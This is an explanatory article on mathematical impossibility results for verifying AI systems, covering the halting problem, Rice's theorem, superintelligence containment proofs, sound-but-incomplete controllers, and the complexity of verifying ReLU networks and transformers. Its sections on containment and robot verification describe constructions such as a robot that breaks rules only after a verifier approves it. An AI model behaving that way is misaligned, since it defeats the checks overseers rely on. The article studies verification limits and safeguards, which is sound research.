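# Formal impossibility results for measuring and guaranteeing properties of AI systems

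## What it means to measure or guarantee a property of an AI system

An impossibility result is a mathematical proof that no procedure of a given kind can perform a given task. In the best-known examples, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no reasonable list of axioms yields exactly the true statements about the natural numbers, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can determine, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. Researchers have since proved impossibility results about AI systems. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than forty results relevant to AI, not all of them rigorously proved, and sorted them into five categories by mechanism.

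These theorems matter because much of what people want to know about an AI system is what it won't do. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while safety research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. An engineer can show that a system translates contracts by having it translate one, but to show that no user can make it reveal a password, the engineer has to show that every input anyone might try would fail.

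### Properties, specifications and verifiers

A property of an AI system is either a yes-or-no condition or a quantity. The running example is the condition "never outputs the word X", where X is a fixed word such as a password. A related quantity is the share of inputs on which the system outputs X.

"Never outputs X" is a behavioural property (the technical literature says "semantic"), which means it depends only on what the system outputs for each input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats such a property as a set of functions, where a function is a rule that pairs inputs with outputs. A system has the property if the function it computes belongs to the set, so two programs with different code and identical outputs either both have the property or both lack it. A structural property concerns the description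 of the system. The paper's example is "has at most 100 states", which anyone can check by counting. Another is "the source code does not contain X". A text search can check this quickly, but the result is little evidence of how the program behaves, because a program can assemble X letter by letter, and a program that does contain X may never reach the line that prints it.

A specification is a precise statement of the property a system should have. Even a rule about a single word needs one, to settle whether a lower-case version, the word spelled out with hyphens, or a French translation counts. A verifier is a procedure that determines whether a system has the property, and it checks only the specification as written. Verifiers need not be programs. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) includes individual mathematicians, scholarly communities and human–machine combinations,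 and points out that a proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) notes that a test suite, used as a verifier that accepts any program passing all the tests, is unsound because such a program can still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. The paper also describes Verus, a tool that checks programs against formal specifications, as sound but incomplete. The soundness of Verus is relative to the specification and to the software that the check relies on.

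A guarantee is a verdict that cannot be wrong as long as its stated assumptions hold, such as "This system never outputs X, provided that the hardware works as described." A measurement is weaker. It is an estimate of a quantity with a stated error and a stated chance of exceeding that error, such as "On inputs like last month's, this system outputs X less than once in a thousand times, and the method behind this figure goes wrong at most 5% of the time." *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the difference with sorting: programmers accept a sorting algorithm because they can prove that it puts every list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

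### Easy, expensive and undecidable questions

How hard is it to verify that a system never outputs X? The answer depends on which systems the verifier has to handle.

The easiest case is a finite lookup table, which stores one answer for each possible input. The verifier reads each answer and looks for X. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the table, which is manageable for modern computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* estimates that a task needing 17 steps per item takes under a minute for a billion items.

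A system can also be described by a circuit instead of a table. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates that turns input bits into output bits, and a neural network that runs at finite precision on inputs of bounded length is equivalent to one. The circuit is a compressed form of the table, which makes its properties hard to check. With 300 input bits there are 2^300 possible inputs, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The verifier could try them all in principle, but not in any feasible amount of time.

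There is probably no fast method for telling whether a circuit can output X that works for every circuit. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For any such formula, an engineer can easily build a circuit that reads an assignment of values, evaluates the formula and outputs X if the result is true. That circuit can output X exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a fast method for telling whether circuits can output X would also give a fast method for SAT.

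SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, the proof is the satisfying assignment. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that every other problem in NP can be translated into it. "Can this circuit output X?" is NP-complete, and an input that produces X proves the "yes". "Does this circuit never output X?" reverses the answers, so the same input proves the "no". This problem is coNP-complete, which means it is one of the hardest in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Safety questions usually take this second form, because one bad input refutes a safety claim, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm every true one. A question is intractable if a procedure can answer it in principle, but the time or memory needed in the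 worst case grows too fast to be practical.

The last case is arbitrary programs, for which computer scientists use the Turing machine as a standard model. A Turing machine has a finite list of rules and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and the rules determine what symbol it writes, how it moves along the tape and which internal state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the model has two idealisations, an endless tape and no time limit, so it never fails at a task just because it runs out of memory or time. Nearly all computer scientists accept that anything a computer can compute can also be computed by some Turing machine.

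The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however long it runs, answers correctly in every case. He also proved that it is undecidable whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, which is nearly the same as the word X example. Running the program settles the question only if X appears. Until then, an observer cannot know whether to keep waiting.

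### Four forms of impossibility result

Nearly every theorem about the limits of measuring or guaranteeing properties of AI systems takes one of four forms, and the word X can illustrate each.

Some impossibility results show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it has a given property. Turing proved this for the property of ever printing a given word, and Rice's theorem extends it to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

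*No algorithm works fast enough in the worst case.* The circuit example is of this form. Such theorems usually assume P ≠ NP, the conjecture that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several recent cases, including settings in which it is coNP-complete to verify that an AI's decision rule meets a strict safety requirement. Großmann adds that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Experience with SAT supports this, since SAT solvers now quickly settle many instances with millions of variables, though they still fail on some small ones.

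*No amount of evidence suffices.* Suppose that a verifier sees only a system's outputs, and that the system accepts inputs of any length. After any finite number of tests, some inputs remain untested. Agarwal considers two systems that give the same answers on every tested input. One never outputs X, but the other outputs X on an untested input. The verifier cannot tell them apart, so it must give both the same verdict. It is unsound if it certifies both, because the second can output X, and incomplete if it rejects both, because the first never does. Faster computers would not help, because the verifier lacks information.

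*No system has all the listed properties at once.* Consider a system that must never output X and must also repeat, word for word, whatever the user types. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but no system can meet both, because a user can type X. Serious results of this form are less obvious. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gives advice in a contest between an attacker and a defender. The advice must always let the defender work out a best strategy, must fail to let the attacker do so in at least one contest, and must be equally available to both. If the attacker is at least as good at computing as the defender, and can do certain standard calculations, no advice meets all three requirements. Any two are compatible, as long as the attacker cannot solve every contest unaided. For instance, advice given privately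 to the defender can meet the first two, and giving no advice meets the last two.

Only this fourth kind of theorem shows that no system has the desired properties. The others limit what a verifier can establish, but a system may still have the property.

### The order of the quantifiers

Many misreadings of these theorems come from swapping the order of "for every" and "there is". For every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than all the others. Similarly, when a property is undecidable, for every verifier there is a program on which that verifier gives a wrong answer or no answer, but it does not follow that there is one program on which every verifier fails.

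Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of programs, never to a single program. For any one program, either a verifier that always answers "never outputs X" or one that always answers "can output X" is correct, though only by luck, and it would be useless for other programs.

It can take centuries to learn whether a particular machine will ever output X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computability describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts if it finds one. Suppose the machine outputs X when it finds a counterexample. For more than three hundred years, no mathematician could say whether that would ever happen. Andrew Wiles then proved the theorem, which showed that the machine never outputs X. His proof settled this one case without using a general verifier.

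*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case above a certain complexity. This limit applies to each verifier separately, so a different verifier may certify a case that the first one missed.

Published work does not always distinguish the two patterns. Gumbau Mezquita's central principle, the "Expressivity Invariant", states that if a system is general enough, no algorithm can certify its safety. That is a claim about each such system, whereas the undecidability theorem behind it concerns the class of all programs, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts elsewhere in the paper that a verifier can settle the question for a single fixed, finite system at one moment. A counterexample to the claim about each system is a program that runs any code a user types in and prints the results word by word,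 after removing every word equal to X. This program can carry out any computation that a computer can, and a proof of a few lines shows that it never outputs X.

An impossibility result does not show that a particular system is unsafe. A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to certify a system without finding a fault in it. Systems that are hard to verify may also be rare. Compilers and other automatic tools successfully analyse most programs that people write, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

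The class of systems matters as much as the quantifiers. Agarwal points out that today's deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so they are not strictly Turing machines and undecidability does not apply to them directly. They are closer to the circuit, because a procedure could answer the question in principle, though it may need an impractical amount of computation.

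### Levels of access

What a verifier can establish also depends on its access to the system. It may have only samples, such as a month of chat logs that someone else collected. If X is absent from the logs, that is evidence about how the system behaves on the kinds of input those users happened to send. A verifier with black-box access can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but nothing else, so it can try the inputs most likely to produce X. For a lookup table with a million entries, it needs all million queries to be certain that X is absent, because any unchecked entry could contain X.

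White-box access, the ability to read a system's code, weights or internal activity, can make an impossible task trivial. Agarwal gives the example of a classifier with a single parameter between 0 and 1, which outputs 1 for every input above that parameter. The specification requires the parameter to be at most 0.05. Classifiers with parameters 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those numbers, so queries outside that range cannot distinguish them. A verifier that can read the parameter only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal states the theorem as a limit on every fast verifier, but the proof covers only what a verifier learns from queries, so the theorem is better read as a limit on black-box access.

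Some properties of a system cannot be determined from its outputs, even with unlimited queries. For example, two systems might never output the password X, one because it stores X but blocks it at the last step, and the other because it never contained X. If their outputs agree on every input, whether a system contains X is non-identifiable from its outputs, meaning that different values of the hidden quantity fit all possible observations equally well. Brcic and Yampolskiy attribute such limits to a loss of information, since different internal states produce the same outputs and no amount of output data can recover the difference. Reading the weights might reveal whether the system contains X.

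Access to the training process also gives an auditor the training data, the training code and the intermediate versions of the system. The auditor could then search the data for a rare trigger phrase that someone had planted to make the finished model output X. But the training history is not enough to establish how the model will behave, because a model whose training data never contained X may still put it together from its letters.

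More access to a system helps most when the verifier lacks evidence, and much less when the obstacle is computation. Turing's theorem holds even if the verifier has the complete program, and the circuit problem is coNP-complete even if the verifier can see every gate.

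## Why no program can check the behaviour of every other program

Most proofs that a property of AI systems is undecidable start from the halting problem. They show that anyone who had a verifier for the property could use it to tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

### The halting theorem

Turing's proof relies on the fact that a program is text, so one program can take another program, or itself, as input. Suppose there is a program called Halts that always finishes and correctly determines whether any program p stops on any input x. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses Halts to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. If p would stop, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops.

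When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts returns that G stops, and it stops if Halts returns that G runs forever. Halts is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Half of the halting problem is still solvable, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can confirm that it boils but can't confirm that it never will. No procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one could, a computer could run it alongside the program being checked. Eventually either the program would stop or the procedure would confirm that it never will, which would solve the halting problem.

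Ordinary search programs can defeat a verifier, as well as self-referential programs like G. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof without self-reference. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a given polynomial equation, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do this for every equation. A program that tries all combinations of numbers and stops at the first solution will halt exactly when the equation has one. A halting verifier would therefore solve Hilbert's problem, so no such verifier can exist. Self-reference still enters indirectly, because the usual proof that Hilbert's problem is undecidable contains an argument like the one about G.

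### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. A program's behaviour here means the function it computes, which is undefined for any input on which the program never finishes. A program that loops forever on every input computes the nowhere-defined function. The proof has two cases, depending on whether this function has the property.

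Suppose first that it doesn't. An example is the property "gives an answer to every input". Choose any program q that has the property. Then, for any machine M and input w, write a new program N that does the following on input y:

1. It simulates M on w and discards the result.
2. If the simulation finishes, it runs q on y and returns q's output.

If M stops on w, N gives the same outputs as q, so it has the property. If M runs forever on w, N never reaches the second step, so it computes the nowhere-defined function and lacks the property. A verifier for the property, given the text of N, would therefore show whether M stops on w, without anyone having to run N.

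Now suppose the nowhere-defined function does have the property. "Never outputs X" is an example, since a program with no output never outputs X. Choose a program q that lacks the property, such as one that prints X, and build N in the same way. Then N lacks the property if M stops and has it if M runs forever. A verifier would again solve the halting problem, with the answers reversed. Gumbau Mezquita gives the proof in this form.

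The second case also explains why prohibitions are harder to confirm than to refute. A single output of X refutes "never outputs X". But a procedure that eventually confirmed every program that never outputs X could also be used to confirm every machine that never stops, which no procedure can do. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that if a rule about visible behaviour divides programs into two groups, no procedure can confirm every member of the group that contains the silent program.

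For some rules, no such procedure exists for either the programs that obey the rule or the programs that break it. One example is the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. One program handles request number n by simulating M for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and answers if it has not. This program obeys the rule exactly when M never stops. Another program simulates M to the end before it answers anything, so it breaks the rule exactly when M never stops. A procedure that confirmed every program that obeys the rule, or every program that breaks it, could therefore confirm every M that never stops, which no procedure can do.

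### Alfonseca and colleagues on containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; first version 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting theorem to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They made the generous assumption that its designers have a precise definition of harm, then considered whether a program could keep the AI from causing any.

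The paper divides containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. Control(R, D) calls Harm and stops R from running on D if the result is TRUE, or allows it if the result is FALSE.

To show that Harm is impossible, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time. Running T cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans() only if T stops on I, so it causes harm exactly when T stops on I.

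If Harm were computable for every program and input, computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would show whether program T stops on input I. The result would be TRUE if T stops and FALSE if it runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm is not computable, and neither is Control, which depends on it.

This proof covers the class of all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the AI can simulate any Turing machine on any input and that its programming language contains an operation like HarmHumans(). This makes the AI as general as the programs in the theorem, but it doesn't show that every such AI is impossible to verify. The program described earlier, which runs any code but removes every X from the results, is equally general, yet it is provably harmless if outputting X is the only harm. *On Controllability of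 AI* (2020) similarly remarks that the containment proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the AI's program in isolation. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, and it isn't true of verification in general, as the example of Fermat's Last Theorem showed.

### A perfect controller and a cautious one

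Control must allow every harmless program and block every harmful one, which the theorem shows is impossible. The task becomes possible if Control may also block some harmless programs. For example, a controller could spend an hour searching for a proof that a program is harmless, then allow the program if it finds one and block it otherwise. This controller always finishes, and it never allows a harmful program as long as its rules of proof are sound.

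Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will have, at best, a small but positive error rate. A cautious controller can limit its errors to blocking harmless programs. How much this matters depends on what those programs are for. Pérez-Acle describes the controller's task as finding a set of programs that a computer can recognise and that includes every program the controller must allow and none it must refuse. The controller can either allow or block harmless programs that nobody needs.

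Engineers already build such controllers. Pérez-Acle's examples include the verifier for eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe. Another example is proof-carrying code, where each program arrives with a proof of its safety that the receiving computer only has to check.

Every sound controller, meaning one that never allows a harmful program, blocks some harmless programs. For any such controller, one can write a program that runs the controller on the program's own text, causes harm if the controller would allow it, and does nothing otherwise. (A standard technique lets a program reproduce its own text.) A sound controller cannot allow this program, because the program would then cause harm. So the controller blocks it, and the program is harmless. The program is only slightly longer than the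 controller. A person who knows that the controller is sound can work out from this reasoning that the program is harmless. A second controller could be given that knowledge, but if it is also sound, it would block a harmless program constructed from it in the same way. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses the same construction for other properties.

A controller may also have to block programs that do not refer to it. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true, so a sound controller has to block it until someone proves the conjecture.

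Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, left out those whose status the analysis couldn't settle, and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. Hard cases were therefore rare in this sample, but programs this short provide little evidence about the software that a capable AI would write, and no evidence about an attacker who chooses a program because the controller will get it wrong.

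### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to robot programs. The theorem concerns programs that take one input and either produce an output or run forever. A robot program repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting for as long as the robot is switched on, and it has to complete each cycle in a limited time. The proof of Rice's theorem constructs a program that simulates another machine and waits for it to stop. A robot would freeze during that wait, so the construction doesn't produce a valid robot program.

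van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, get around this by spreading the simulation over many cycles. Their robot obeys the rules while it simulates a Turing machine in the background, 100 steps per cycle. If the machine stops, the robot switches to a program that sometimes breaks the rules. The robot always obeys the rules exactly when the machine never stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every robot, whether it will always obey.

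This robot needs unlimited memory, because the simulated machine may use more and more tape. The paper's second theorem drops that requirement and concerns a robot that can send another robot either an acceptable instruction or an unacceptable one. The robot uses the verifier to predict which instruction it will send, then sends the other one. The argument works even if the verifier is not an algorithm, but the robot must be able to query it or run a copy. This version of the argument therefore does not rule out a verifier that no robot can query and that needs much more memory than a robot has.

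Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a closer counterpart of Rice's theorem. They describe a robot's behaviour by the endless streams of situations and responses that it can produce. A robot has a property if all its possible streams satisfy it. An idle robot, which never does anything, takes the place of the nowhere-defined function:

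- If the idle robot has the property, choose a robot that lacks it. The new robot idles while it simulates a Turing machine, and behaves like the chosen robot if the machine stops.
- If the idle robot lacks the property, choose a robot that has it. The new robot behaves like the chosen one during the simulation, and becomes idle if the machine stops.

In both cases, the new robot has the property exactly when the machine never stops. The robot can run the simulation itself or leave it to a cloud computer that reports back.

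The theorem covers only properties for which a delay doesn't repair a violation. A stream that breaks the rule must still break it when a period of idling is added before it, and an idle stream that breaks the rule must still break it when a period of activity is added before it. "Never hits a pedestrian" meets this condition, but "greets the user in its first response" does not, because an idle stream breaks that rule and adding a greeting before it repairs the violation. A verifier can decide the greeting property by running the first cycle on each of the finitely many situations that the robot's sensors can report at the start.

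Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads a robot's program, tests the robot for a finite time, and then gives a verdict. They construct a robot that breaks the rules only after the verifier has approved it. This argument requires the robot to have access to the verdict, so it does not apply if the verifier keeps the verdict secret. But if the verifier is an algorithm, the argument from the halting problem still applies.

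### Systems built to halt

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend designing systems to be correct by construction. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but stress that developers choose which systems they build. Developers can start with a finite set of components that provably have a property, and combine them in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

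The paper's main example is the property of always halting. Each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a network with a finite number of layers always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and pass each output to a judge, a program that returns 1 if an output is acceptable for its input and 0 otherwise. This makes it decidable whether every output is acceptable, but, as with circuits, the check is usually impractical.

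Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having the judge check each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. To protect the password X, the judge could be a text search for X and the substitute a refusal. The combined system then never outputs X, whatever the network does, and proving this doesn't require understanding the network.

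This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. A program that recognises harmful advice is much harder to write than one that recognises a password, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. The substitutes may also make the system less useful.

Undecidability can also arise when developers turn a language model into an agent. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that the marker will appear, so deployed systems impose a maximum length. An agent program runs a loop that calls the model, carries out the action the model outputs and adds the result to the next input. Every call finishes, but the loop might not. If the agent can also store unlimited notes, it can simulate a Turing machine by carrying out one step per call. Whether the agent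 ever takes a given action is then undecidable in general.

Some guarantees hold despite the loop. A judge that checks each message before the agent sends it can keep X out of every message, however long the agent runs. To prevent the agent from splitting X across two messages, the judge would need a record of earlier messages. A judge that checks only single messages cannot guarantee that the agent ever completes its task.

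Melo and colleagues propose to restore decidability with a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps, or with a mechanism inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state. They also suggest a utility function that subtracts a penalty that grows with time, so that continuing eventually becomes worse than stopping. This safeguard is weaker because it gives the agent a reason to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will.

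The paper goes too far when it states that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. Consider a program that takes a whole number n, simulates a Turing machine for n steps, and outputs X if the machine has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs X requires deciding whether the machine ever stops, which no program can do for every machine. The inputs must therefore be limited as well. The 2^L method limits them, and so does a fixed limit on the total number of steps, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in that time. Even then, the system may not be aligned. As Melo and colleagues point out, a guarantee of halting only makes it possible to check.

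### One finite system or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting the problem to finite, halting systems moves the difficulty elsewhere without removing it. The objection rests on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which states that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a network of connected computers. First-order logic is a formal language with expressions for "and", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object".

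The proof again uses the halting problem. The complete record of a computation that stops is a finite structure, whose objects are moments in time and squares of tape. For any Turing machine, a logician can write a sentence stating that a structure is such a record, meaning that it starts correctly, each moment follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the machine reaches its halting state. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the machine stops. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would confirm every case of non-halting, which no algorithm can do.

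Gumbau Mezquita uses finite structures to represent the hardware and environments in which an AI might run. A verifier can check a safety property in any one structure by exhaustive search, but no algorithm can determine, for every safety property, whether it holds in all of them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced AI needs a guarantee covering every structure because it may modify itself, and adds a separate theorem about self-modification.

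A developer can reply that they need to certify only the system they intend to build, not every possible configuration. The reply also works for many systems at once. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence, but a person or a program can still prove particular sentences for all finite structures. One short proof shows that the filter that removes X works on a computer with any amount of memory. The systems that Melo and colleagues assemble from proven parts also form an infinite family with a shared proof. Gumbau Mezquita's objection is stronger when a system changes in ways the proof doesn't cover, because the old certificate no longer applies.

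### Real computers are finite

Every real computer has a finite memory, so strictly speaking its behaviour is decidable. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different configurations. Suppose it receives its input at the start and then runs without outside interference or random choices. After 2^m steps it must have returned to an earlier configuration, and from then on it repeats itself. If it hasn't output X by then, it never will.

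A version of the argument about G also applies to programs with limited memory. Pérez-Acle shows that a verifier that is right about every program using m bits of memory must itself use at least roughly m bits. If it needed much less, one of those programs could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own text and do the opposite of what the verifier predicted. Melo and colleagues conclude that in practice, checking one computer takes a larger computer, which would take a still larger one to check.

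Time is a greater obstacle than memory. A megabit of memory, a tiny amount by modern standards, already allows about 2^1,000,000 configurations. Melo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should design systems to stop within a limit closer to 2^80 steps, which is more than a trillion trillion, rather than rely on hardware being finite.

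## Properties that can be checked in principle but cost too much

A neural network with a finite number of layers always halts, and a verifier can determine whether it ever produces a forbidden output by checking a finite number of cases. However, there can be too many cases to check in practice.

### The linear regions of a network

Much of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total z. It outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z when z is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off").

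A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions with flat sides. Each region contains all the inputs that produce one pattern of on and off units. With that pattern fixed, the network computes a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

This makes verification decidable even if the inputs are real numbers, of which there are infinitely many. The verifier checks, one pattern at a time, whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Each check is a linear program, a problem with only linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2^n patterns. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test case called ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions.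 Each network has only 300 units but up to 2^300 patterns.

### Encoding a formula in a network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that determining whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The example below follows the outline of a benchmark, described by Ladner and colleagues, that adapts this idea.

Take the formula (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b), which is true when exactly one of the variables is true. The network has two inputs, a and b, which can be any numbers from 0 to 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each of the two clauses gets a unit that outputs 1 when the clause is false:

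- r₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when a and b are both 0.
- r₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when a and b are both 1.

The network's first output is y₁ = 1 − r₁ − r₂. If the inputs are truth values, y₁ is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Fractions cause a problem, because y₁ is also 1 when a and b are both ½. A second output detects them, using two more units per variable:

y₂ = [ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)] + [ReLU(b) − ReLU(2b − 1)]

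Each bracket is 0 if its variable is 0 or 1, and positive for anything in between. Suppose the system outputs the forbidden word X exactly when y₁ is at least 1 and y₂ is at most 0.

| a | b | r₁ | r₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Outputs X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

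The system outputs X for exactly the assignments that make the formula true. A verifier can find them region by region. The six units allow 64 patterns, but the square of possible inputs contains only six regions, separated by the lines a = ½, b = ½ and a + b = 1. In the region where a is at most ½, b is at least ½ and a + b is at most 1, the outputs are y₁ = a + b and y₂ = 1 + a − b. The system outputs X there only if a + b ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 + a, which are both true only at a = 0, b = 1.

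Adding the clauses (a OR NOT b) and (NOT a OR b) makes the formula impossible to satisfy. Their units are ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). At each corner of the square, one of the four clause units outputs 1. The system then never outputs X, but a verifier has to rule out every region to prove this.

The same construction works for clauses with three variables. SAT is easy when every clause has at most two variables but NP-complete when clauses can have three. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v units. A fast method for deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network can output X would therefore also solve SAT quickly. As with circuits, the safety claim "never outputs X" is coNP-complete, but papers often call verification NP-complete because they state the problem as a search for a counterexample.

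### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, which processes a sequence of tokens and uses attention to combine information from different positions. In deployed models, each position receives a weighted average of information from many positions (softmax attention). Theorists often study a simpler version, unique hard attention, in which each position receives information only from the position with the highest score, and ties go to the leftmost or rightmost position.

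In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that determining whether a transformer with unique hard attention accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete. Acceptance is a yes-or-no output, so it could stand for outputting X. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This result rules out a fast algorithm without relying on an unproven conjecture, whereas the NP-completeness of ReLU verification rules one out only if P ≠ NP.

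The proof relies on the fact that small transformers can check very long counts. Suppose an input consists of blocks numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary. At the end of each block, the transformer attends to the end of the previous block and checks that the number has increased by one. A transformer that does this for N-bit numbers can be small, but it accepts only inputs with 2^N blocks.

Bergsträßer and colleagues then let the count restart many times, so that each count forms one row of a grid of blocks. For each block, attention can select the most recent block with the same number, which is in the same column one row earlier, and the transformer checks that the two fit together. Such a grid can record the computation of a Turing machine that uses about 2^N squares of tape, with one row per step. The shortest input that the transformer accepts can then have at least 2^(2^N) rows, which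 is about 10^308 for N = 10.

The result depends on the design. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favour of the earliest position instead of the latest, the problem is in NEXP, the class in which every "yes" has a proof of at most exponential length. The problem is still intractable, but probably easier than EXPSPACE.

Transformers are Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, only under stronger idealisations. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it can write unlimited text and read it back, and if its numbers have unlimited precision. Verification is undecidable for such transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues also cite a 2026 proof that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers whose precision is finite but has no upper limit.

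Verification is still hard at the fixed precision of deployed models, because the EXPSPACE result holds even with a constant number of bits per value. Their fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens they can process at once, matters more because it excludes the enormous inputs on which the proof depends. If the window's length counts toward the size of the problem, "can this model output X?" is in NP, because any input that produces X fits in the window and a computer can check it by running the model.

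A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound black-box verifier may need about that many queries.

### Yao's alignment trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that as AI systems become more capable, society will demand ever lower error rates, while verifying those rates becomes intractable. Yao defines a system's error as the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. The main complexity theorem states that, for systems above a threshold of expressiveness, it is coNP-complete to verify that the error is within a sufficiently small tolerance.

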